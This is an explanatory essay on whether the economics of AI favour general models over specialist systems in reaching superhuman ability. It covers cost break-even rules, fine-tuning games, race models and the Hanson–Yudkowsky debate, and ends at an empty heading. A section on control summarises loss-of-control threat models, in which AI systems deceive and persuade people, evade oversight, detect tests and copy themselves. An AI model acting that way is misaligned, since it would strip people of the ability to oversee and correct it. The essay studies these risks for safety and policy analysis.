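# Do the economics of AI favour general models reaching superhuman ability before specialist ones?

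## What general and specialist AI are, and why the order of arrival matters

Most modern artificial intelligence (AI) comes from machine learning, in which a developer runs a program on many examples and the program's internal settings change until its outputs fit them. The examples can all concern one kind of work, such as forecasting the weather, or they can be text, images and computer code about nearly everything. A developer can sell a system trained on the broader mix to customers in unrelated trades. Most private investment in AI now goes to a few laboratories that build these broad systems. That investment could make broad systems the first to outperform the best human experts, but systems built for a single field could still get there sooner. Which happens first depends on economics as much as on computer science.

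A general model is a single trained model that its maker sells for use across many unrelated kinds of work. It is usually a large language model, a system that learns from text and produces text. People use OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, to draft letters, write software and ask about their health. A frontier model is a general model at or near the best performance available at its date. A specialist system does the work of one domain. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. A hybrid system combines a general model with specialist training, data or tools. Med-Gemini is a hybrid, a version of Google's Gemini model that the company adapted for medicine. A system is superhuman at a stated task when it does that task better than the best human experts, as chess programs do, or, where humans do not do the task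 unaided, better than the best earlier method.

The line between general and specialist AI is a convention, and researchers and regulators draw it in different places. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, divide systems into narrow and general, and class AlphaFold as narrow. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer five levels of generality, the highest being a system that can do every human cognitive task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, counts AlphaFold's successor AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt it to many problems about molecules. European Union guidance is narrower.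 According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can generate language, images or video. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, models for weather forecasting or gaming are excluded even above that threshold if they lack broad abilities. On the definitions above, AlphaFold 3 is a specialist, since everything it does concerns molecules. Someone who follows the Safety Report's usage would credit its successes to general AI, even while agreeing about the facts.

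Specialist systems achieved the early successes. In 1997 IBM's chess machine, Deep Blue, defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman play at the board game Go after training on human games, and a 2017 version did so by playing only against itself. In 2020 AlphaFold predicted protein structures more accurately than any earlier method. That same year OpenAI published GPT-3, a single language model that could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic, and the leading laboratories turned towards general models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper from April 2025, still rated most general models well below human experts on many tasks. That judgment soon became outdated. The Safety Report, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, found that leading general systems performed at or above expert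 level on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects, though they still failed at some basic tasks.

### Two yardsticks for "superhuman"

For some tasks, such as proving theorems and writing software, the natural comparison is with people, because an examiner can give people and machines the same problems and count the correct answers. The comparison is clearest in chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the best program of 2024 an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) of 3643, compared with Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882, the highest rating any human has held. That gap gives the program an expected score of almost 99%. Few other fields have such clear data. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to its levels framework, criticises existing benchmarks for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

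For weather forecasting and for predicting molecular binding (how tightly a candidate drug sticks to its target), the best earlier method is a more sensible bar than an unaided human. Forecasters have relied on physics-based software for decades, and even very old weather programs would count as superhuman against a person without tools. AlphaFold is harder to classify. Morris and colleagues call it superhuman because it outperforms the world's top scientists, but those scientists measured protein structures in the laboratory or ran older software. Morris and colleagues also ask whether the human in a comparison may use tools. Their example is driving, where the informative comparison is between a self-driving car and a person with modern driver assistance.

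The choice of comparison standard can decide whether general or specialist AI counts as reaching superhuman ability first, before anyone runs a test. Human chess players improve slowly, so they set a nearly fixed standard, while software improves every year. If the standard is the best earlier method and that method is a specialist AI system, a general model has to beat the specialist to count as superhuman, so it can only come second.

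Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would measure AI systems by how fast they learn new tasks instead of comparing them with people. They point out that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that many useful tasks lie outside anything people can do. Their measure has some merit as a goal for research, but it is less helpful for safety, where the comparison with people matters because people have to stay in control.

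### Two claims in one question

The expectation that general models will be superhuman first usually rests on two claims, which are easy to run together:

1. **The funding claim:** commercial incentives concentrate money on general models.
2. **The arrival claim:** money decides which kind of system is superhuman first.

The funding claim rests on ordinary economics. Vipra and Korinek observe in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that a general model costs a great deal to train but very little to run for one more customer, and that its potential market may be the entire economy. Few specialist products offer investors a potential market that large.

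The claim about order of arrival needs separate evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues at length that most progress in AI has come from more computing power, more data and better algorithms, all of which money can buy. This shows that spending helps, but leaves open whether a dollar spent on a general model improves performance on a particular task as much as a dollar spent directly on that task. The superhuman systems the paper lists are all specialists: Deep Blue, the quiz-show machine Watson, the board-game programs and AlphaFold.

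The funding claim can be true even when the arrival claim is false. Suppose a laboratory spends $20 billion on general models and sells them to law firms, software companies and hospitals. A company of forty people spends $40 million on a system that predicts cracks in railway bridges, using vibration recordings that it got from three national railways and that aren't on the internet. The general models received 500 times as much money, so the funding claim is true. But almost none of the $20 billion was spent on bridges, and the laboratory's training data contain no vibration recordings. The small company's system beats the best bridge inspectors in its second year, and the general models do so five years later, if at all, so the arrival claim is false for bridges.

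If inspectors instead did most of their work by reading maintenance reports and reasoning about them, a general model might overtake them before anyone founded the bridge company. The model has learned from an enormous amount of technical prose, and the money the laboratory spent on improving it for lawyers might also make it better at inspection.

Whether a general or a specialist model reaches superhuman ability at a task first therefore depends largely on how much of the spending on general models carries over to that task (researchers call this transfer) and on who holds the data. It also depends on how much the task costs to master. If $40 million is enough, the billions more spent on general models don't matter. The answer may well differ between fields. A system that is superhuman across many unrelated fields would be general by definition, but how many specialists will have come before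 it is an open question.

### Why the order matters for control

The order matters most for the risk that an AI system comes to operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for this: the system has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and its deployment gives it the opportunity. The relevant capabilities include planning and acting autonomously, deceiving and persuading people, evading oversight, recognising when it is being tested, and copying itself. A system would need to use several of these together, in sequence and over long periods.

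A general model that surpasses experts in many fields may be able to break into computers, persuade people to help it, plan how to combine these steps, and improve its own successors. A specialist surpasses people in only one field. AlphaFold, for example, can predict protein structures better than any structural biologist but can't do any of these other things. Morris and colleagues therefore expect the most extreme risks to come from systems that are both broad and far above ordinary human skill, and they expect the risks of narrow systems to come mostly from how people use them. They add that the order in which a general model gains skills also matters, because strong chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning would be dangerous.

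Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some think loss of control is implausible, and others take human extinction seriously. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 empirical studies on eight relevant properties, including agency, which has generality as a component. The overall grade was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence was weak mostly because the test settings were artificial, and it covers only systems available by mid-2025, a generation behind the frontier. The argument about order therefore rests more on reasoning about what seizing control would require than on observation.

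If specialists do come first, people would have a period with very strong tools but no single system with the whole combination of abilities. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for pursuing this outcome deliberately, by building controllable tools instead of AGI. This may offer less protection than it seems to, though. A system that surpassed experts only in AI research would still be a specialist, but it could bring a broad superhuman successor within reach quite fast. General models can also operate other software, so one with only middling skills of its own might already have much of the dangerous combination if it had access to a superhuman hacking program.

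A specialist can also do great harm without AI seizing control. A system that excelled only at designing pathogens, or only at breaking into power-grid computers, would need a person to choose the target, and some people would do so. The EU's extra duties for models with systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so a sufficiently narrow specialist would escape those duties however dangerous its field.

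### How to count hybrids

Many systems that do expert work will be hybrids of general and specialist AI, so which kind came first can depend on how one counts them. For example, a hospital group might license a general model, train it further on ten million X-ray images, and end up with a system that reads scans better than any radiologist.

One option is to credit the success to whoever built the base model. The laboratory paid for the original training, so the success would count for general models. Similarly, under European Commission guidance, a company that modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. If the base model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the hospital group would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP to become the provider. A realistic training run on X-rays might use a ten-thousandth of that.

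Another way to classify a system is by which stage of training gave it the ability. The base model could not read X-rays at expert level before it was trained on the hospital's images, so by this measure the success counts as specialist. The compute used in each stage is a poor guide, since a short training run on rare data can supply nearly all of a skill. A better check would be to test the base model without the X-ray training, and then a new network trained only on the X-rays. The ability is general if the base model does nearly as well as the fine-tuned one, and specialist if the new network does.

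When both of those fall well short, the result can't fairly be credited to either general or specialist AI, and it makes more sense to treat hybrids as a third class. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) does something close to this by adding a "broad" column between narrow and general. The drawback is that a third class can take in most of the interesting cases, leaving few that help answer the original question.

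How to classify a specialist system adapted from a general model depends on the purpose. An investor who wants to know whether the laboratory's billions paid off has reason to look at the base model. For the risk of losing control, the finished system matters, so an X-ray reader that can still write code, persuade and plan counts as a general model with one more skill.

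## When one general model costs less than many specialist ones

Vipra and Korinek describe general models as expensive to train and cheap to run, with a third cost for each field in which a model needs further training. This third cost is much smaller than the cost of the original training. General models therefore have economies of scale, because the average cost per use falls as more people use them. They also have economies of scope, because one model can serve several markets that would otherwise each need their own product.

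A specialist system also costs much more to build than to run, so it can have economies of scale too, but only the general model has large economies of scope. The economic case for the general model therefore depends on how many markets it can serve and how much it saves in each.

### A break-even rule

A simple formula gives the number of markets a general model needs. The formula is an illustration made for this question, not a published result, and the dollar amounts are invented. Suppose there are N domains, and that:

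- F is the fixed cost of the general model.
- a is the cost of adapting it to one domain.
- S is the fixed cost of building a specialist for one domain.
- d is the extra inference cost in one domain, meaning how much more the general model costs to run than the specialist would over the life of the product.

Leaving out the running costs that both approaches share, the general model costs F + N(a + d) in total and the specialists cost N × S. The general model is cheaper when

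N > F / (S − a − d)

as long as S − a − d is positive. That denominator is what the general model saves in each domain, so there have to be enough domains for the savings to repay F.

If a general model costs $1 billion up front, specialists cost $50 million each, and a and d are both $5 million, the general model saves $40 million per domain. Both approaches cost $1.25 billion at 25 domains, and the general model is cheaper beyond that. At 100 domains, it costs $2 billion, compared with $5 billion for the specialists.

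If a specialist costs only $1 million and the other figures stay the same, the general model never becomes cheaper, no matter how many domains it covers. Adaptation and extra computing come to $10 million per domain, so the general model costs $9 million more than a specialist in each one, even before counting the original $1 billion. Much easier adaptation could change that. If a and d were $100,000 each, the general model would save $800,000 per domain and break even at 1,250 domains.

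Real domains differ, and a general model doesn't have to serve all of them. Suppose 30 domains are like the first example and 200 are like the second. A general model sold only in the 30 expensive domains saves $1.2 billion, which more than covers its fixed cost. Specialists still serve the 200 cheap domains. The cheapest arrangement for a whole economy is probably a mixture like this.

The formula works only if both kinds of system do the job equally well. If breadth makes a model better or worse at a particular task, comparing costs alone will be misleading.

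### What moves the break-even point

The fixed cost matters much less once a laboratory has paid it. A laboratory that already sells its model to lawyers and programmers can enter a new domain for a + d, which is $10 million in the first example, compared with $50 million for a new specialist model. One new domain is therefore enough to justify the move, rather than 25.

However, several laboratories each pay F to build similar models. If four laboratories each spend $1 billion, the industry needs more than 100 domains to break even, compared with 25 if only one did. Vipra and Korinek point out that a single producer would in principle be most efficient because it would avoid this duplication, although it would also have a great deal of market power.

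F has also been rising fast. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revision of their earlier paper, Korinek and Vipra (2024) cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems has roughly tripled each year. If F tripled each year and nothing else changed, the break-even number in the first example would rise from 25 to 75 after one year and 225 after two. As F rises, a market of a given size can support fewer laboratories. But better models should also enlarge the market, and Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster. A specialist model that matched the newer general model might also cost more.

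The cost of adapting a general model depends partly on who holds the data. Vipra and Korinek give the example of a healthcare provider that fine-tunes GPT-4 (trains it further) on its own records of how it treats patients. OpenAI would have to acquire such data before it could sell healthcare services itself. Vipra and Korinek therefore expect the makers of general models to find it difficult to replace firms in other industries entirely.

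According to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), developers can also adapt a general model to a narrow field fairly easily, for example by training a small set of additional settings or by letting the model look up relevant documents. Widening a specialist is harder because training on unrelated material often destroys what the system had already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A company with an excellent specialist in one domain therefore has no cheap way to turn it into a product for another.

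The adaptation cost can also fall with experience. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents a two-period economic model in which a company builds an application on one developer's AI model and a rival developer enters later. As people use the application, the company learns to adapt the first developer's model more cheaply, which gives it a reason to stay. The developer can speed this up by sharing more information about its model, but doing so can also make rival models easier to use. A developer might therefore keep the adaptation cost higher than it could be to protect its own sales.

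The extra inference cost grows with use, while the cost of building a specialist doesn't. Suppose each use of the general model costs five cents more than the same use of a specialist. At a hundred million uses, d is $5 million, as in the first example, and at a billion uses it is $50 million. The general model then costs $55 million per domain in adaptation and extra computing, so a $50 million specialist is cheaper even if the laboratory paid off F long ago.

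Growth in the market can therefore favour either approach. Timothy Bresnahan and Alfonso Gambardella made a similar distinction in *The Division of Inventive Labor and the Extent of the Market* (1998). The maker of a general tool gains when more kinds of user enter the market, since it can spread its costs over all of them, but when each user becomes larger, users may find it worth paying for something that fits their own needs.

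Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres. Yet Google was already making its own AI chips, and Amazon and Microsoft were designing theirs. These companies use so much computing power that a chip fitted to their own work can repay the cost of designing it. By the same reasoning, specialist AI should be most competitive where one narrow task comes up billions of times, such as checking card payments for fraud, while general models should do best where the work is varied and no single task comes up very often.

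### How a laboratory and a specialist firm share the work

The company that pays F is usually not the company that pays a, and neither will invest without a share of the revenue. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model the relationship as a game between a generalist, which makes a base model, and a domain specialist, which adapts it. The game has three stages:

1. The two companies bargain over δ, the generalist's share of the eventual revenue.
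2. The generalist chooses how good to make the base model and pays for it. Its performance level is α₀.
3. The specialist chooses how much to improve the model and pays for that. The final performance level is α₁.

In the basic version, revenue equals final performance. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the generalist brings the technology to a performance level of 21, and the specialist then raises it to 25. The generalist gets 80% of the revenue, so it receives 20 and the specialist receives 5, and each subtracts its own costs.

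The way to solve the game is to start from the last stage and work backwards. Suppose the generalist's cost is c₀α₀² and the specialist's is c₁(α₁ − α₀)², so that each further improvement costs more than the last. The specialist keeps improving the model until one more unit of performance would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. This happens after an improvement of (1 − δ)/2c₁. The generalist reasons in the same way and stops at δ/2c₀. The final performance is the sum of the two:

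α₁ = δ/2c₀ + (1 − δ)/2c₁

A larger share for one company gets more effort out of that company and less out of the other.

The main result is that the two companies will often share revenue even when their costs are very unequal. If the specialist can improve performance at a tenth of the generalist's cost, a generalist that could dictate the terms would still take only about 53% of the revenue. It earns more from half the revenue of a good product than from all the revenue of a poor one. One exception is that a generalist with this power takes all the revenue if the specialist's costs are at least as high as the generalist's.

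With the quadratic costs above and a single domain, though, the product performs best when all the revenue goes to the company with the lower costs. If that company is the specialist, the generalist gets no revenue and invests nothing, so the system is purely specialist. Laufer and colleagues note that this all-or-nothing outcome occurs only with quadratic costs. When costs rise more steeply, some sharing improves performance, although most of the revenue still goes to the lower-cost company.

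The game can also have many specialist firms, each in its own domain. Laufer and colleagues find that these firms fall into three groups. Contributors improve the general model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers don't bring it to their domain.

With many domains, economies of scope can raise performance as well as cut costs. The generalist pays for the base model once but collects revenue from every domain. If n identical domains each pay it the same share, the quadratic formula for the base model becomes α₀ = nδ/2c₀, so its performance rises in proportion to the number of domains. This formalises the idea that broad markets lead to more capable general models. But the result depends on using a single number for the base model's performance in every domain. This implies that an improvement lawyers pay for helps bridge inspectors just as much, which may be far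 from true.

Laufer and colleagues normally assume that both companies get nothing if they fail to agree, which leaves out the possibility that the specialist builds its own system. Suppose it can build one from scratch, with the same cost formula. If there is only one domain, a specialist with lower costs than the generalist will turn down any deal that takes a share of its revenue. If there are n identical domains, it will turn down every deal only if its costs are at most 1/n of the generalist's, so in a market of 25 domains they would have to be at least 25 times lower. A broad market is therefore a strong reason to build on a general model, provided that the improvements carry over.

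### Why the cheaper approach may still come second

Investors decide domain by domain, and nobody decides for the whole economy. They will fund a specialist whenever they expect its own market to repay S, regardless of how much other domains could save by sharing a model. In the first example, the general model saves $3 billion across 100 domains, but an investor who expects $500 million in revenue from one of those domains will still spend $50 million on a specialist for it.

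The table gives three invented domains, with amounts in millions of dollars. It leaves out F, which the laboratory has already paid.

| Domain | Expected revenue | Cost of a specialist (S) | Cost of using the general model (a + d) | Who enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large market | 500 | 50 | 10 | Both |
| Small market | 20 | 50 | 10 | General model only |
| Small market with a cheap specialist | 5 | 1 | 10 | Specialist only |

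In the second domain, a general model is likely to reach superhuman ability first because nobody builds a specialist to compete with it, as they do in the first domain. There may be many domains like the second, each too small to attract its own investors.

The winner of that race depends on each side's annual spending relative to its threshold, the total it must spend to surpass the best experts. Suppose the specialist company spends $10 million a year and has a threshold of $50 million, so it gets there in five years. The laboratory spends $1 billion a year on its general model, but very little of that helps in this domain, so its threshold is $50 billion. It has 100 times the budget and 1,000 times the threshold, so it takes 50 years.

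The result changes if the laboratory's budget grows quickly enough, for example by tripling each year. The laboratory will then have spent $40 billion after four years and will pass $50 billion early in the fifth, most of a year before the specialist company reaches its own threshold. If the specialist company doubled its budget to $20 million a year, it would be first again, after two and a half years. Rapid growth can make up for a very high threshold, but it is hard to sustain. The laboratory's budget for the fifth year alone would be $81 billion, and as Korinek and Vipra observe, no sector can grow faster than the economy forever.

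Extra spending may also buy less speed than these figures imply. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the pace of AI research rises with the square root of the computing power a laboratory puts into it, so 100 times the computing power makes research only ten times as fast. Gan did not estimate this relationship from data. If it is roughly right, a general approach that needs more than ten times as much research progress as a specialist one will lose to it even with 100 times the computing power.

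Investors' expectations can also affect which comes first. Suppose a specialist costs $50 million to build and would earn $20 million a year until a general model caught up. Investors will fund it if they expect that to take three years, since it would earn $60 million, but not if they expect two, since it would earn only $40 million. If they all expect two years, nobody builds the specialist, and the general model comes first even if it takes five. In this case, heavy spending on general models determines the order by discouraging investment in specialists.

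Something similar happened with computer chips, as Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth described in 2021 in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. For decades, general-purpose processors improved so quickly that a chip designed for one task soon lost its advantage. Sales to many industries paid for better processors, which attracted more buyers. When progress slowed, specialised chips kept their advantage for longer, so more companies switched to them. That left fewer customers to pay for improvements in general-purpose processors.

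The slowdown can have a large effect. Suppose a specialised chip is ten times as fast as a general one. General chips catch up in less than six years if they improve by 50% a year, but need about 30 years if they improve by 8%.

If AI follows the same pattern, specialist models will look like poor investments while general models are improving quickly, and will become attractive again if progress slows. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model trained on one subject may get better at another, while a processor doesn't get better at one program by running others. Large users can also adapt a general model, as in the fine-tuning game, so they don't have to choose between buying a standard product and designing their own from scratch.

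### How competition affects the incentives

Laboratories spend more on general models because they hope to win an enormous market. Imitation makes that spending less profitable, because rivals can catch up before the leader recovers its costs.

Korinek and Vipra saw both effects in November 2024. A year earlier, they had described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else. By the time they revised the paper, 16 laboratories had models that outranked the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard based on users' ratings of competing answers. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of supplying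 one more unit, so no seller recovers F.

Laboratories may still have good reason to pay the cost of a general model if they expect to dominate the market later. Korinek and Vipra compare them to the internet platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Unlike those platforms, a laboratory with better general models can use them to write code and do research, and so build the next model faster. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. If progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the leader could pull steadily further ahead. An investor who believes in this loop will be willing to spend far more on general models than their present sales justify.

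Economists have recently built formal models of AI races, mostly to study safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect a negative payoff from achieving AGI. In an account by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

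In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can lower the risk when there are few firms, by leaving more room for safety work, but they raise it when there are many. The important result for the contest with specialists is that both money and rivalry make general AI arrive earlier.

Gan's model gives some idea of how much earlier. In it, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. With a common limit on their research, they would take 69 months. However, Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and adjusted the model so that racing laboratories would put half of their computing power into research. The figures therefore illustrate how a race could work and are not a forecast.

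Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its findings immediately. No laboratory could get ahead, so there would be no reward for speed, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common limit. Real imitation is slower and less complete, so the leader keeps some reward. How much imitation discourages spending depends on how long a lead lasts.

Other models give firms reasons to wait:

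- In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms that are level with each other pause when their technology is only slightly ahead of what safety measures can handle. If it is far ahead, they race.
- Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can make firms deploy AI too early. But firms may also hold back in order to learn from their rivals' experiments.
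- Standard investment theory recommends waiting when an investment is very uncertain. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that the fear of being overtaken can outweigh this advice, and applies the argument to the United States and China.

Race models help explain why money flows to general AI even when it looks unprofitable or dangerous, so they support the funding claim. They give much less support to the arrival claim, because in Gan's model and in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, everyone is competing to build the same broadly capable AI. Neither model includes a specialist AI that might reach superhuman ability in one domain sooner.

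The race could hold specialists back indirectly, since they need some of the same chips and engineers. Korinek and Vipra describe both as scarce and report very high salaries for people who can build frontier models. Laboratories bidding for both may raise S for everyone else. Imitation, by contrast, helps companies with specialist knowledge. Meta has let most companies download and modify its Llama models for free, so a firm with good data can build a hybrid from a capable base that Meta paid to develop, and pay only for adaptation and running costs.

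Competition may also lead the makers of general models to concentrate on particular skills. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers who divide their effort among several capabilities. The developers tend to produce similar models when they are equally good at improving each capability, but when each has an advantage in a different area, their models develop different strengths and some developers may specialise. A laboratory that can't stay ahead in everything might therefore put most of its effort into one valuable field, such as programming. Its general model could become superhuman in that field long before it did in others, partly because the laboratory had treated the field much as a specialist company would.

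## The argument over whether breadth or focus produces more ability

Money spent on a general model may improve its performance on a particular task a lot or hardly at all, depending on how learning works. Researchers were arguing about this long before anyone sold a large language model, and they still disagree.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on knowledge and architecture

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They argued over whether "foom" could happen, meaning that one AI system improves itself within weeks or even hours until it is far more capable than anything else. To answer that, they had to ask what makes a system good at many things.

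Hanson thought ability came mostly from accumulated knowledge. He sympathised with Douglas Lenat, whose Cyc project employed people to enter facts about the world by hand, on the theory that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. On this view, competence in any field requires a lot of knowledge specific to that field. Hanson expected many companies to build and trade specialised components, which would keep any single laboratory from getting far ahead in everything.

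Yudkowsky thought the design of the learning system mattered much more. He attributed people's advantage over chimpanzees in nearly every kind of work mainly to a better design. Hanson replied that the improvement looked like a one-time gain that let people accumulate knowledge through culture.

Nine years later, Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's new self-taught version of its Go program AlphaGo, as evidence for his side. It reached superhuman play in three days, and it played better without the centuries of human Go knowledge it had discarded. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that the program was not a general AI. Hanson answered that computer science already had plenty of simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He said that most useful software combines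 such tools in complicated ways, and he thought better evidence would come from seeing how complex the broadest systems turned out to be.

The broadest systems today are language models, and their development supports each man on some points. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, sides with Yudkowsky about Cyc, since language models have far surpassed it without its database. It sides with Hanson on several other points. AI developers have largely settled on one architecture, the transformer, so an improvement made for language often helps with speech and images too. Computing power has also mattered more than Yudkowsky expected. He had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind roughly as smart as a human.

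Hanson seems to have been right that an AI system needs to know a great deal, but wrong about how it would get the knowledge. In 2008 he expected AI systems to be able to use Cyc's orderly entries well before they could use random human writing, but language models learned directly from the writing. This helps general models in any field whose knowledge people have written down. But the common architecture also helps specialists, because a small company can take a published transformer design and train it only on its own data.

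### Bounded services or one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a future closer to Hanson's. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents and another design circuits. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a single general agent could, without any one service having general ability.

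Gwern Branwen had already argued against a similar hope in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool gives advice and waits for a person to act on it, while an agent acts on its own. Branwen expected agents to outcompete tools commercially because people are slow, and to become more intelligent because an agent can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how much computing to use on each problem. Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, two AI safety researchers, replied to Drexler directly in 2019. Both took seriously the idea that bounded services would come first, but were less sure than Drexler that unified agents would add little afterwards.

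One argument for a general model is that separate services lose information when they hand work to one another. If a company plans a factory, a soil problem may change the layout, the budget and the choice of insurer. A single model that has read everything may identify these effects, whereas a soil service may report only what the layout service requested. But people can test a soil service on its own and replace it when it fails.

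This dispute is as much about agents as about breadth. A task limited in time and scope doesn't require a narrow model, since one general model can translate a contract for one customer and check a circuit for another. Drexler could therefore be right about how people will use AI even if a few general models provide nearly all the services.

### What the bitter lesson favours

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research. He argued that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a field into their programs, and that this had helped for a while, but that search and learning, simpler methods that could use more computing power, had eventually overtaken them.

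The essay is about general methods, though people often cite it in favour of general models. DeepMind's AlphaZero shows that a general method can produce specialist models. It used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting with only the rules of each. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go.

Goldfeder and colleagues, whose 2026 paper argues for specialisation, accept the bitter lesson because they expect that developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold. But such a system would still gain from concentrating on proteins.

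The lesson can favour a specialist in a field with a good simulator, but it does give some support to general models where data are scarce. AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed to make use of extra computing power. A system that diagnoses a rare disease can't generate more patients. Once it has learned what it can from the existing records, extra computing power is of little use unless the developer adds data from elsewhere, such as records of related diseases or medical textbooks, which makes the model broader.

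### The case for focus

Goldfeder and colleagues begin with the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search and optimisation in 1997. These show that every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose a system has to guess the answers to two new yes-or-no questions. If all four possible pairs of answers are equally likely whatever the system saw in training, it will get one answer right on average, the same as guessing by coin flip.

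A system can therefore do better than chance only if it makes assumptions that fit its problems. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a system well fitted to a narrow target outperforms one that tries to cover everything. They use the theorem partly to argue against definitions of AGI that require ability at anything computable, and it is a good argument against those definitions.

The theorem has much less bearing on real problems, which are a tiny and orderly fraction of the possible ones. Most possible problems are pure noise, in which the past gives no clue to the future. In the real world, nearby places have similar weather, sentences follow grammar, and the same physics applies to bridges and aircraft. An assumption such as "prefer the simpler pattern" can help with all of these. The theorem doesn't favour specialists either, since they also do no better than chance over all possible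 problems. Whether one set of assumptions can serve medicine, law and engineering well depends on what those fields are like, which the theorem doesn't address.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that, with a finite amount of energy, a system that learns a few tasks should outperform one that divides its effort among endlessly many, since each task's share shrinks towards zero. This argument is stronger, but it assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others.

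Some invented figures show how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion evenly across 100 domains, while a specialist company spends $50 million on one of them. The laboratory spends only $10 million directly on that domain and $990 million on the rest. If t is the fraction of the other spending that carries over, its effective spending there is

$10 million + t × $990 million

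With no transfer, the specialist is far ahead. The two are level at about 4% transfer, and at 5% the laboratory is ahead, with the equivalent of $59.5 million. In practice, transfer varies with the training material, and a laboratory's thousandth legal textbook surely helps less with bridge inspection than its first physics textbook.

Transfer can also be negative. A model that learns several tasks uses the same internal settings for all of them. If examples from one task push a setting up and examples from another push it down, training may leave it at a value that suits neither. If t were −0.5%, the laboratory's $1 billion would be worth only about $5 million in the specialist's domain, half of what it spent there directly.

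Developers can reduce this conflict by using different parts of a model for different inputs. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called a router sends each input to a few of the model's many sub-networks. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that developers who use this design are admitting that specialisation works. They doubt that a system trained both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would match a protein specialist, unless it specialised internally in a similar way.

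That exception weakens the case for specialist models considerably, because a mixture-of-experts model is still a general model. If internal specialisation is enough, negative transfer is a reason to design general models carefully, but not a reason for separate companies to build separate systems.

Their main practical example is AlphaFold, which set a new standard by concentrating on a single scientific problem. But no general model at the time was a serious competitor, so AlphaFold's success can't show that training on other subjects would have made it worse. They also point out that planning problems can become impossibly slow to solve in the worst case, and that a specialist can avoid this by handling a restricted set of situations. A general model can do the same once it has identified the problem, and they acknowledge that planning is often possible in practice.

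*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay by a self-described outsider, presents the case for focus as a bet that 1,000 different narrow networks will outperform one AGI at a real business or military objective, given equal data and computing power. The bet may be sound, but general and specialist systems rarely have equal resources.

### A plan for many small specialists

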